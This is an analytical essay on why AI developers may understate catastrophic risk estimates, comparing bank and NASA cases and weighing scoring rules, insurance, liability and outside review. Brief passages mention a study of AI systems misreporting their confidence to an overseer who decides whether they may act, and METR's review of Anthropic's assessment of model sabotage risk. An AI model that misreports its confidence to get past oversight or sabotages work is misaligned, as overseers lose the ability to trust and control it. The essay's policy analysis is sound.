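A common form would standardize what developers report, but the developers would still fill it in themselves. Banks that calculate their own risk for regulators have reported figures that were too low, especially when that saved them the most money. Nobody can check AI developers the same way, because they rate catastrophic risk mostly in words and the catastrophes haven't happened. The evidence about them is less direct and concerns how they test models, what they publish, and which changes to their safety policies they announce.

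### Why a low figure pays

Suppose a regulator bars any model with more than a 0.5 percent yearly chance of causing a cyberattack that does $1 trillion in damage, and a developer's honest estimate for its new model is 1 percent. Safeguards that halve the risk would cost the developer $3 billion in delay and lost sales, and would reduce the world's expected loss by $5 billion a year. But if the developer is worth $100 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss falls by at most $0.5 billion a year. A company that cared only about money would therefore rather report 0.5 percent than add the safeguards.

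Fixing the limit on acceptable risk in advance stops a developer from declaring a 1 percent risk acceptable, but Koessler and colleagues admit that it also strengthens the motive to understate the estimate, the only thing the developer can still adjust. They think companies still have this motive, though a weaker one, when they use estimates only to set capability thresholds, because they can tell how an estimate would affect the threshold.

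No current AI law sets such a limit, so developers gain little today by reporting a low probability. They would gain much more under the certification system that SaferAI's researchers describe.

### Lowering a figure without a false statement

Suppose a thorough analysis puts the yearly chance that another invented model, Model Z, causes an incident with more than 50 deaths at 3 percent. The developer could make these choices one after another.

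| Choice | A possible defence | Figure so far |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out loss-of-control scenarios, a third of the total | Nobody can estimate them | 2% |
| Cover six months instead of twelve | A newer model will have replaced this one | 1% |
| Give the model fewer attempts and less computing power in tests | Few criminals could afford more | 0.5% |
| Assume that safeguards stop 90 percent of misuse instead of 80 percent | No tester has got past them recently | 0.25% |
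| Consult only the more optimistic half of the available experts | They know the model best | 0.125% |
| Report the median instead of the mean | One extreme opinion shouldn't decide the result | 0.05% |

The final figure is 60 times lower than the first, and the developer can justify every step. The effects in this example are invented, but such choices can matter this much. In the worm study by Halstead and Righetti, estimates of the chance of an attack differed ninefold depending on whose answers were used. A larger token budget improved results on the simulated network attack by 59 percent, which suggests that testing effort matters too.

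Some choices are easier to spot than others. A reader can see that a figure covers six months and roughly double it to estimate the risk for a year. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends that companies report results from before and after they apply safeguards, which would expose the fourth choice. But readers can't tell from the number alone that a company left out a scenario or that the panel was unusually optimistic.

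A developer that made all six choices to get under a limit might violate the state laws' ban on misleading statements. The state would have to show that the developer was not acting reasonably and in good faith, which could be difficult if six different teams had each made one choice.

### Banks and their trading losses

Regulators require banks to fund part of their assets with shareholders' money, called equity or capital, so that shareholders absorb losses first. Riskier assets require more of it. Since the 1990s large banks have been able to use their own models to measure the risk of the securities they trade. The main measure is value at risk. If a bank reports a one-day value at risk of $100 million at the 99 percent level, it expects to lose more than $100 million on only one trading day in 100. Under the rules that applied before the 2008 financial crisis, the bank multiplied this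 by the square root of ten, to cover ten days, and then by at least three:

3 × √10 × $100 million ≈ $949 million.

A bank that reported $80 million instead would need about $759 million, which frees $190 million.

These estimates are unusually easy to check, because the bank's actual profit or loss is known the next day. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted the days on which losses exceeded the reported figure at 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe, using 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013. If the reported figures were accurate, losses would exceed them on 1% of trading days, or about 0.63 times per quarter. The actual rate was 0.09 per quarter from 2002 to 2006, about 1.5 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 after that. The average over the whole period, 0.54, was close to the expected rate because the many breaches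 in 2007 to 2009 offset the few in other years.

The crisis surprised almost everyone, so the many breaches in those years don't prove that banks understated their risk. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity ratio fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, an increase of more than twice the overall average number of breaches. Banks that are short of equity gain most from reporting a low value at risk, since raising more equity is expensive for them. Greater risk-taking can't easily explain the result, because a bank that took more risk should have reported a higher value at risk and had no more breaches than before.

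Begley and colleagues tested whether the models of struggling banks had simply got worse by comparing banks on either side of a regulatory threshold. A bank with up to four breaches in the past year stays in a "green" zone, while one with five or more faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank just below the threshold therefore has a stronger reason to avoid another breach than one just above it, which already faces much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. This comparison isn't conclusive alone, because a fifth breach may itself be a sign of a poor model, but the main result also held when the researchers controlled for earlier breaches.

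They also found that reported risk, which should rise when markets have been volatile, rose less at banks with little equity. This suggests that those banks used their freedom over volatility assumptions to understate their risk. The figures were least informative when regulators most needed them, because the link between low equity and breaches was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress.

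### Banks and their loans

German banks did something similar with ordinary business loans. From 2007, large banks there could use their own estimate of a borrower's chance of defaulting within a year to determine how much capital a loan required. Supervisors had to approve each model first, one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same banks held some loans whose default estimates affected their capital requirements and others whose estimates did not.

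Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used this delay as a natural experiment. A firm might borrow from one bank whose portfolio had been approved and another whose portfolio was still waiting, and both banks had to estimate the firm's chance of default. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that determined capital requirements were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that didn't. At a typical default probability, this cut the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. The gap was larger at banks that were short of capital and at banks whose business was mostly loans.

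The estimates were also too low in absolute terms. If the banks had used actual default rates, the rules would have required €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76 percent. The banks charged higher interest on the loans covered by approved models, so they apparently knew that these loans were riskier than they reported.

There is little sign that banks lowered estimates they had already made, since an existing loan's estimate didn't change significantly when the loan moved into an approved portfolio. The understatement was worst for new loans. For loans made in the year after the reform, estimates fell short of actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than for loans made the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.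 Similarly, an inspector could find no altered figures in an AI developer's records even if the whole process was biased towards low estimates.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, similarly found that among banks that had lent jointly to the same borrower, those with less capital reported lower risk for the shared loan.

### Managers and engineers at NASA

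The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have flown a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68, before it ended in 2011.

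People also disagreed about the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail. NASA managers said 1 in 100,000, engineers at its Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000, so the manufacturer's engineers were far more optimistic than the customer's.

Feynman roughly estimated the risk from the engines' record. They had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and failed seriously about 16 times, 13 times in the first half of that period and three times in the second. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of a surprise was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Known but unsolved problems added to that risk.

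An organisation can narrow its definition of an event, as NASA did with the shuttle engine's turbine blades. US aviation regulators treated a cracked blade as a failure. The shuttle's blades kept cracking, and NASA, in arguing that the engine was safe, came to count only blades that had broken completely. By that definition, no engine had ever failed. NASA also treated earlier flights that had survived damage to the rocket seals as evidence that the damage was tolerable, and one of these seals failed on Challenger. Feynman left open whether managers produced their figure for outsiders or believed it themselves.

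### How far these cases carry over to AI

Banks are the closest parallel to a developer that must report a number to a regulator, and the studies of them are the best designed. They show that large, sophisticated companies understate risk when doing so saves them money, even when supervisors approve their models. But the banks' estimates were only moderately low. The gap for the same borrower was less than a third, far smaller than the tenfold disagreements in estimates of AI risk.

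NASA's managers were wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. One plausible reason the banks erred by less is that they had plenty of data on defaults and daily losses, so an absurd figure would have stood out, while the shuttle had flown only 24 times before Challenger. There is even less data for estimating the chance that an AI model causes a mass killing, which leaves more room for errors like NASA's. However, NASA is a public agency with no shareholders, and its managers were not trying to save capital. Its error is better evidence that people further from the engineering are more optimistic than that companies misreport for profit.

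Researchers found that the banks had understated their risks because losses soon followed. AI catastrophes are too rare to expose low estimates this way, so AI developers have less reason to fear being caught than the banks did.

If AI developers behave like banks, they will be under the most pressure to understate their risk estimates when a delay would hurt them most, for example when a competitor is about to release a better model. Society would also most want a reliable estimate at those times.

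### What AI developers leave out

The most direct criticism of developers' risk reporting concerns test results. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, examines reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies concluded that their models' capabilities weren't too dangerous, but they usually didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion, even though the models often performed well on the tests. This problem was worst for biological threats and cyberattacks. The post also argues that the companies' tests failed to bring out the models' full abilities, and that the companies published too little for outsiders to judge how far the tests fell short. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for the same two dangers but did not share the results.

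This is one critic's reading of older models, but it agrees with a more systematic comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on chemical and biological tests against a reporting standard called STREAM. Every report had some useful details that the others lacked. All were weak on examples of the test questions and on the conditions under which testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, which readers need to tell a hard test from an easy one.

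According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four of the AI agents in one index had a system card (a developer's public account of its safety testing) specific to the agent. The four were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A report on a model alone can miss risks that arise when the model acts through other software.

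The best quantitative evidence of selective disclosure concerns safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) traced 710 commitments across the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. For eight revisions, the developer had published some account of what changed, such as a changelog or an announcement. Those revisions contained 392 material changes, and the published accounts did not convey the substance of 64 percent of them. The share falls to 30 percent if a vague mention of the general area counts as disclosure.

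Developers failed to identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. Across all the revisions that Zhu traced in full, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, although developers also added 173 new ones. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one threshold for AI research as substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the 2020–2024 rate. The new version dropped the figure and the dates, but the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels.

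Zhu makes no claim about intent, and points out that the people who write changelogs may care more about the new measures. Language models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. The models often disagreed about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part, though the difference between weakened and strengthened commitments held when a different coder was used. The study covers promises rather than risk estimates, but it shows that developers described their own documents to outsiders more favourably than the documents support. A risk estimate gives developers far more room for judgment than a changelog does.

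The Future of Life Institute's reviewers similarly judged that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassured the public in ways that didn't match the companies' commercial behaviour and positions on legislation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, so its choice of what to grade is not neutral.

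At NASA, the engineers' figures were much closer to the truth, so it matters whether an AI developer's staff can disagree with the official assessment. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports his complaint that the company rushes from launch to launch, leaving too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

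Days later OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Neither episode shows that OpenAI misreported a risk. But the three researchers feared that the company's handling of the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. If they are right, outsiders are less likely to find out when an employee's risk estimate is higher than the company's.

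### Reasons to overstate

Companies can also lose by reporting too little risk. A developer that published 0.05 percent shortly before a disaster would look dishonest or incompetent, and a higher figure protects it. In calm times, banks seem to have reported more risk than they had. From 2002 to 2006, they had about a seventh as many breaches as accurate figures would have produced. Anthropic's cautious choice of "low" in August may be another example, although that rating had no legal consequence.

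If a model causes deaths, the victims' lawyers can use a low published risk estimate to argue that the company misled people, or a high one to argue that it knew of the danger and released the model anyway. The Future of Life Institute reports a growing number of wrongful-death claims over chatbots and suicide, so developers' lawyers already have reason to think about what the company writes down. The safest legal course may be to give no estimate.

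Some critics suspect developers of exaggerating danger. A warning that a model can break into well-protected systems also advertises its capabilities to customers. Frightening claims may also lead to expensive rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. The German banking reform makes this second motive plausible. Because of compliance costs, only the largest banks adopted the model-based approach, and they then increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to the others. Leaders' support for a pause in AI development also commits them to little, since the Future of Life Institute found that every such offer depended on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time.

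There is much less evidence that developers have inflated their risk estimates than that they have disclosed selectively. The motives to overstate and understate risk don't cancel out, because they apply to different figures. A developer can gain by describing AI in general as dangerous and its own model as safe. A regulator who ties release or costs to a developer's estimate for its own model should expect that estimate to be too low, whatever the company's chief executive says about the risks of AI in general.

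The regulator couldn't correct for understatement by, say, doubling every reported figure. Banks appear to have overstated their risk in calm years and understated it in the crisis, and the understatement was worst at banks short of capital. A fixed correction would penalise careful developers and still be too small for those under the most pressure.

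## Can rules make honest reporting pay?

If a developer gains by reporting a low figure, a regulator could try to offset that gain with penalties. For ordinary forecasts, such as tomorrow's weather, statisticians have formulas that penalise a forecaster least, on average, for an honest report. For rare disasters, these formulas require fines that no developer could pay. Rules are more likely to work if they penalise things that happen or come to light before a disaster, or if they reduce what a developer gains from a low figure.

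### Two formulas that reward honesty

A proper scoring rule is a payment or penalty formula under which a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting its true belief. Suppose a developer reports a probability r that some event will happen. Under the quadratic rule, also called the Brier score, it pays

K(1 − r)² if the event happens and Kr² if it doesn't,

where K is a stake that the regulator sets. Under the logarithmic rule it pays

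−K ln(r) if the event happens and −K ln(1 − r) if it doesn't.

Suppose the developer believes there is a 30 percent chance of a security incident this year, and the quadratic stake is $1,000. If it reports 30 percent, it pays $490 after an incident and $90 otherwise, an average of $210. If it reports 10 percent, it pays $810 or $10, an average of $250. If it reports 50 percent, it pays $250 either way.

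The same holds for any true probability p. The expected quadratic penalty is

K[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²] = K[p(1 − p) + (r − p)²].

The developer can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when r equals p. Under the logarithmic rule, the extra cost of a false report is

K[p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))],

which is also zero only when r equals p.

These results assume a forecaster that cares only about its average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes that a rule can stop being proper if the forecaster dislikes financial risk. A developer that was especially averse to a huge fine would report a somewhat higher probability of disaster than it believed, because a higher report reduces the penalty after a disaster. A regulator can adjust the formula to correct for this, but only if it knows how much the developer dislikes financial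 risk.

### Why the formulas fail for rare disasters

Suppose the true yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent, and reporting 0.1 percent instead is worth $1 billion to the developer because it gets the model under a limit.

Under the quadratic rule, the expected penalty for the misreport is (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 of the stake. The stake must therefore exceed $1 billion divided by 0.000081, or about $12 trillion. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected penalty is

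0.01 × ln(10) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.02303 − 0.00896 ≈ 0.0141

of the stake, which must exceed about $71 billion. At those stakes the developer would pay the following amounts.

| Report and outcome | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, no disaster | $1.2 billion | $710 million |
| 0.1%, no disaster | $12 million | $71 million |
| 1%, disaster | $12.1 trillion | $327 billion |
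| 0.1%, disaster | $12.3 trillion | about $490 billion |

The quadratic rule does so badly because it depends on the difference between two probabilities, and 1 percent and 0.1 percent are close together even though one is ten times the other. The logarithmic rule is more sensitive to ratios, but it also weakens as disasters get rarer. If both probabilities were 100 times smaller, the stake under the logarithmic rule would have to be about $7 trillion.

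A developer worth $100 billion couldn't pay any of the amounts in the last two rows. It would lose everything after a disaster whichever figure it had reported, but in a year without a disaster, reporting the lower figure would save it about $640 million under the logarithmic rule. Because bankruptcy caps the fine, the developer would benefit from reporting the lower figure even without the $1 billion gain.

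The problem extends beyond these two formulas. If a regulator can punish a low report only after a disaster, the extra punishment must be at least the gain from reporting low divided by the chance of the disaster. Here that is $1 billion divided by 1 percent, or $100 billion. If the chance is 0.01 percent, it is $10 trillion. After a large enough catastrophe, there may also be no court or government left to collect the penalty.

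The punishment would usually come late or never. Even if five developers each hid a 1 percent yearly risk of disaster, ten years would probably pass without one.

### When the report also decides the release

The $1 billion exists because the regulator uses the report to make a decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) analyses this situation with the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. If the forecaster gets a kickback from the hall's owner, an ordinary scoring rule won't ensure an honest forecast. Boutilier's solution is a "compensation rule", which pays the forecaster enough to cancel out their interest in the decision.

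If releasing a model were worth $1 billion to its developer, a regulator that applied this to AI would pay the developer $1 billion for reporting a risk above the limit. The regulator would need to know how much release was worth, and the developer would have an incentive to overstate it. Boutilier shows that if the decision maker knows the forecaster's stake only roughly, it can limit the misreporting but generally can't eliminate it. Even if the regulator knew the exact value, few legislators would vote to pay companies for building dangerous models.

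Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, suggest setting a stricter limit to allow for dishonest reports instead. They study AI systems that report their confidence to an overseer who decides whether they may act, but the mathematics also fits a company seeking approval for a release. Suppose the regulator wants to approve only models with a risk below 1 percent, and approval is worth $1 billion to the developer. With a logarithmic stake of $71 billion, a developer whose true risk is 1 percent would break even by reporting 0.1 percent, so the regulator can set the official limit at 0.1 percent. Developers with true risks between 0.1 and 1 percent would understate them and pass, as the regulator intends. Those above 1 percent would lose more by understating their risk than approval is worth.

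This would sort the developers correctly, even though many of their reports would be false. But the regulator would have to know what approval is worth to each developer, and it still couldn't collect the fines. If approval were worth $10 billion, the official limit would have to be about 1 in 6 million, and a developer that met it would still owe about $156 billion after a disaster. The public could also no longer learn from the published figures how large the risk was.

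### Scoring events that happen often

Banks' trading losses happen often enough for penalties to work. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the current international standard, a bank whose 99 percent value at risk is accurate should have two or three "exceptions", or days with losses above that estimate, in 250 trading days. The multiplier in the bank's capital requirement is 1.5 with up to four exceptions, rises to 1.7 at five, and reaches 2 at ten. At ten, the supervisor may also stop the bank from using its own model.

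The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that the higher multiplier should bring an underestimate back to the 99 percent standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that a bank's estimate covers losses on only 98 percent of days. If losses follow a normal distribution, raising the estimate by about 14 percent corrects this. The correction depends on each bank's own record, so it doesn't penalise careful banks for others' errors.

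Even 250 observations a year leave a lot of room for error. By the Committee's calculations, an accurate model has a 10.8 percent chance of producing five or more exceptions, and a model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should has a 43.9 percent chance of staying below five. A tenfold understatement would be obvious because it would produce about 25 exceptions a year. But five developers each reporting one yearly probability of catastrophe would take 50 years to produce 250 observations. And under an earlier version of these penalties, banks still understated their risk.

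A regulator could score developers on more frequent events that precede a catastrophe. Abaluck lists several that would show whether forecasts are accurate, including security incidents short of disaster, signs that models can replicate on their own, and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Suppose the regulator calculates each developer's catastrophe estimate from its forecasts of 20 such events. Each event has a true chance of 30 percent, but the developer reports 3 percent to gain the same $1 billion. Underreporting raises the expected quadratic penalty by 0.27² = 0.0729 of the stake per event, so a stake of about $690 million on each event would offset the gain. A $100 billion company could pay the total of about $14 billion.

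The weak point is estimating the risk of catastrophe from these events. The same record of break-ins during tests can imply a high or a negligible yearly risk, depending on what share of break-ins would lead to disaster. If developers chose that share themselves, they could forecast incidents honestly and still report a tiny risk of catastrophe. The regulator would have to set the share, which would probably be wrong but would at least be the same for every company.

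Developers could also avoid penalties by not looking for incidents. A bank's losses appear in its accounts, but a break-in by a model may go unnoticed unless someone checks the logs. A scoring system would therefore need rules on monitoring, and it would need to penalize hiding an incident much more heavily than having one.

### Letting companies choose their own figure

The closest precedent for a self-reported risk figure with a penalty attached comes from US banking. In *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995), the Federal Reserve asked for comments on a "pre-commitment" approach, under which a bank would state how much capital it needed to cover its trading losses over a set period, such as three months. If its losses exceeded that amount, it would face fines, higher capital requirements or trading restrictions, which would increase with the size of the excess. The bank could use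 any model it liked, because the penalty would give it a reason to choose a realistic figure.

The Federal Reserve saw a difficulty that also arises with AI. It pointed out that a bank might not care about penalties it would face only if it became insolvent, and asked whether regulators should restrict the scheme to well-capitalised banks.

Ten large banks tried the approach from October 1996 to September 1997 and described the results in their own report, *Pilot Exercise* (Considine 1998). They assumed that the only penalty would be public disclosure, and most committed much less capital than the standard rules would have required. No bank lost more than its commitment, and the banks concluded that the approach was viable.

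*Commentary* (Parkinson, 1998), a Federal Reserve official's response, explains why the trial proved so little. No bank had a loss in any of the four quarters, so a bank that had committed no capital would also have passed. The economists who developed the theory behind the scheme had by then conceded that a uniform fine would not reliably work. The right fine depends on each bank's cost of capital and investment opportunities, which regulators can't observe. An AI regulator would have to know what an early release was worth to each developer, which may be even harder to estimate.

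Parkinson favoured a penalty other than a fine. Banks could choose their own figure above a minimum, but a bank whose losses exceeded its figure would return to the standard rules, with a larger multiplier, for an extended period. An AI regulator could similarly let developers make their own estimates until their forecasts of incidents proved too low, and then impose a cautious official estimate.

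### Insurance and bonds

Insurance turns part of a future loss into a premium that the developer pays now. The insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it has a reason to doubt a low estimate. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes that governments require the few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance for specified catastrophes. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

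Insurers don't sell this cover now. Trout writes that existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers told him they might cover a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of about 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout. The market would probably fail much past $500 million. He suggests that governments encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and threaten to make insurance companies provide joint cover if the developers don't. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where American Nuclear Insurers has engineers inspect plants and charges according to what they find.

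Premiums alone would do little to offset the $1 billion gain. For $2 billion of cover, a premium equal to the expected payout would be $20 million a year at a 1 percent risk and $2 million at 0.1 percent. The developer's premium would therefore differ by only $18 million a year depending on which figure the insurer accepted. A $1 billion difference would require about $111 billion of cover. The insurer also has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $2 trillion, since it pays $2 billion in both cases.

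An insurer's power to refuse cover could matter more. If a developer can't legally release a model without insurance, the insurer can demand better safeguards or more testing first, and the whole value of the release depends on the insurer's approval. Trout would therefore bar developers from using "captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and have little reason to challenge its figures.

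There are good reasons to doubt insurers too. They have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, but the September 11 attacks and the business losses of the COVID-19 pandemic caught them unprepared. Critics of the approach cite insurers that underpriced risks to win customers or helped them hide information to avoid liability. Trout still thinks even a crude price based on the size of a developer's operations would discourage companies from releasing models too fast.

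A bond is simpler. The developer deposits money before the release and forfeits it if a catastrophe happens, so the developer can't avoid the loss by going bankrupt. But to make honesty pay in the main example, the developer would have to forfeit at least $100 billion more after the low report than after the honest one. A $10 billion bond would reduce the expected gain from a low report by at most 1 percent of $10 billion, or $100 million.

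### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would apply this rule to frontier developers. It covers harms such as 100 or more deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one developer's models within 12 months. Victims could recover the full amount from any developer that contributed to the model, and a developer couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the model had acted on its own. No state has enacted the bill.

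Liability could remove the motive to understate risk. In the earlier example of the $1 trillion cyberattack, a developer that had to pay all the damages would want the $3 billion safeguards and would gain nothing by hiding the 1 percent risk. But a developer worth $100 billion couldn't pay in full, so it would again have a motive to understate the risk. According to the bill's findings, these harms can be too large to insure against, yet the bill doesn't require developers to hold insurance or set money aside.

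Benjamin Gil Friedman's proposal, summarised in Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them can't pay. It is modelled on the state associations that pay claims when an insurer fails. With five developers worth $100 billion each, the safeguards in the example would cut the industry's expected loss by up to $2.5 billion. That is less than the safeguards' $3 billion cost, but the other four companies would have a strong reason to question the fifth's estimate.

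Strict liability would also make it safer for a company to write down a high estimate, because a victim suing under the model bill doesn't need to show that the company knew of the danger. The estimate could still hurt the company in a suit for negligence or fraud, which the bill also allows.

### Lies that someone can discover

A regulator can punish a false statement before any disaster happens. If it has a 20 percent chance of discovering that a developer published a figure it didn't believe, a fine of more than $5 billion would outweigh the $1 billion gain. A punishment that depends on the disaster would have to be at least $100 billion. The fines in current law are far smaller. California's $1 million maximum wouldn't deter this developer even if discovery were certain, and under the FRONTIER Act's daily limit, a violation would have to last almost three years to cost $1 billion.

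Abaluck proposes stronger penalties for developers that deliberately hide information from regulators' AI forecasters. These include large civil fines, criminal liability, and suspension of permission to train or release frontier models. Suspension suits this problem because it takes away what the developer gained by lying, even if the regulator doesn't know how much that was.

The chance of discovery depends largely on employees. California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who handle serious safety risks and who report a substantial danger or a violation of the law to the authorities. An employee who knew that the published estimate was far below the internal one could therefore go to the attorney general. But this works only if someone has lied. The German banks that underestimated defaults seldom altered existing figures, and if every team at a developer made slightly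 optimistic choices, an employee might have nothing definite to report.

An internal prediction market could show what those employees believe without any of them having to accuse the company. Staff would trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price would roughly reflect the probability they assign to it. Abaluck suggests AI companies give employees money they must use for trading, because prices are uninformative when few people trade. Contracts on a catastrophe would work badly, since the payout would come too late to matter to a trader, but contracts on security incidents would pay out within months.

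Employees may also have a stake in the result. Boutilier mentions a company division that distorts its forecasts to win research money. A researcher with $1 million in company shares has more to gain from a reassuring price than from winning a few thousand dollars in the market. The company could limit this incentive by sending the prices only to the regulator, not to investors.

### Rewarding a high estimate

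Most of these proposals try to penalize low estimates, but a regulator could instead make the consequences of a high estimate less severe. If a developer that reported 1 percent received help and closer supervision instead of an automatic ban, it would have less to gain by reporting 0.1 percent. If that gain fell from $1 billion to $10 million, the logarithmic stake would need to exceed only about $710 million, and the penalty after a disaster would be about $4.9 billion, which a large company could pay.

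The help could include intelligence on hostile groups, government testers, or assistance in protecting the model from theft. Another option is a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from liability for what it discloses. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested this because companies may otherwise suppress information about risks. They also wanted the details of risk models shared only with trusted technical bodies, which would make competitors less likely to use a frank estimate in their advertising.

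For decades, aviation has protected people who report their own violations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions the immunity provisions of the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, under which pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can avoid a penalty. That system protects individuals who report past events, and nobody has yet tried it with a company's forecast of a catastrophe.

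The protection would have to be narrow. If a high estimate protected a developer from paying for a disaster, the developer would have less reason to prevent one, and even a safe company would report a high risk to get the protection. A better rule would stop victims from using the estimate as evidence but let them sue on other grounds. Combined with strict liability, this rule would do little to weaken victims' cases, since they wouldn't have to prove what the company knew.

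Regulators would also need to stop safe companies from exaggerating their risks to get the help. In the debate over bank capital, the economist Kobayakawa proposed letting banks choose from a menu of capital requirements and penalties. A developer could similarly choose between a low estimate, with light supervision and heavy penalties if incidents exceed its forecasts, and a high estimate, with help, frequent inspections and light penalties. A safe company would prefer the first option and a risky one the second. Parkinson's objection applies here too, because the regulator would need to know a great deal about each company's costs to set the terms correctly.

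The reverse design also can't cover every estimate. Abaluck, who would make a high forecast trigger a pause in development, argues that a 10 percent chance of extinction within a year would require immediate action, and a regulator seems unlikely to answer such a report with only advice and inspections. Some level of risk has to lead to a ban, and a developer whose honest estimate was just above that level would again have a strong reason to report a lower one.

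## Who could check a developer's estimate by making another?

Fines for false statements work only if someone can discover the falsehood, and a company may report too low a figure without lying if its teams each make slightly optimistic choices. An outsider could still expose the low figure by estimating the same risk independently. Outside organisations, chiefly the non-profit METR, have begun to examine developers' claims about catastrophic risk, but so far they have mostly assessed the companies' arguments rather than estimated the probabilities themselves.

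### Audit, review and re-estimation

Suppose Model X's developer reports a 0.3 percent yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. An audit would check whether the company ran the hacking tests it had promised and reported the results accurately. A review would examine the reasoning, and the reviewer might object that the tests ignored attacks that begin with a stolen password. In a re-estimation, an independent team would work out its own probability for the same attack, perhaps 2 percent.

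The six choices that cut Model Z's figure 60-fold show what re-estimation can add to audit and review. An auditor could find that the company had followed its procedures, and a reviewer might accept each choice as defensible. But a second team making its own choices would probably get a much higher figure, and the company would then have to explain the gap.

Illinois will require compliance audits starting in 2028. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would review a developer's safeguards, and the government could order an assessment to reproduce the verifiers' findings. METR reviews arguments and runs its own tests, but it states its published conclusions about catastrophic risk in words such as "low", as Anthropic does.

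### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts, agreed that the risk was low, and noted one disagreement that slightly reduced its confidence. For a later report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again read the unredacted text. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of its internal critique. METR also assessed whether Anthropic had good reasons for removing passages from the public version.

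The two organisations disagreed more sharply about Anthropic's February 2026 claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) accepted the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of 16 employees, which METR considered too small and its answer options too coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no", which shifts the result by about 6 percentage points in a group of 16. METR also argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it.

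METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the company's evidence. It agreed because its own tests, and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field, supported Anthropic's conclusion. A reviewer without its own tests could only have reported that Anthropic's case was weak.

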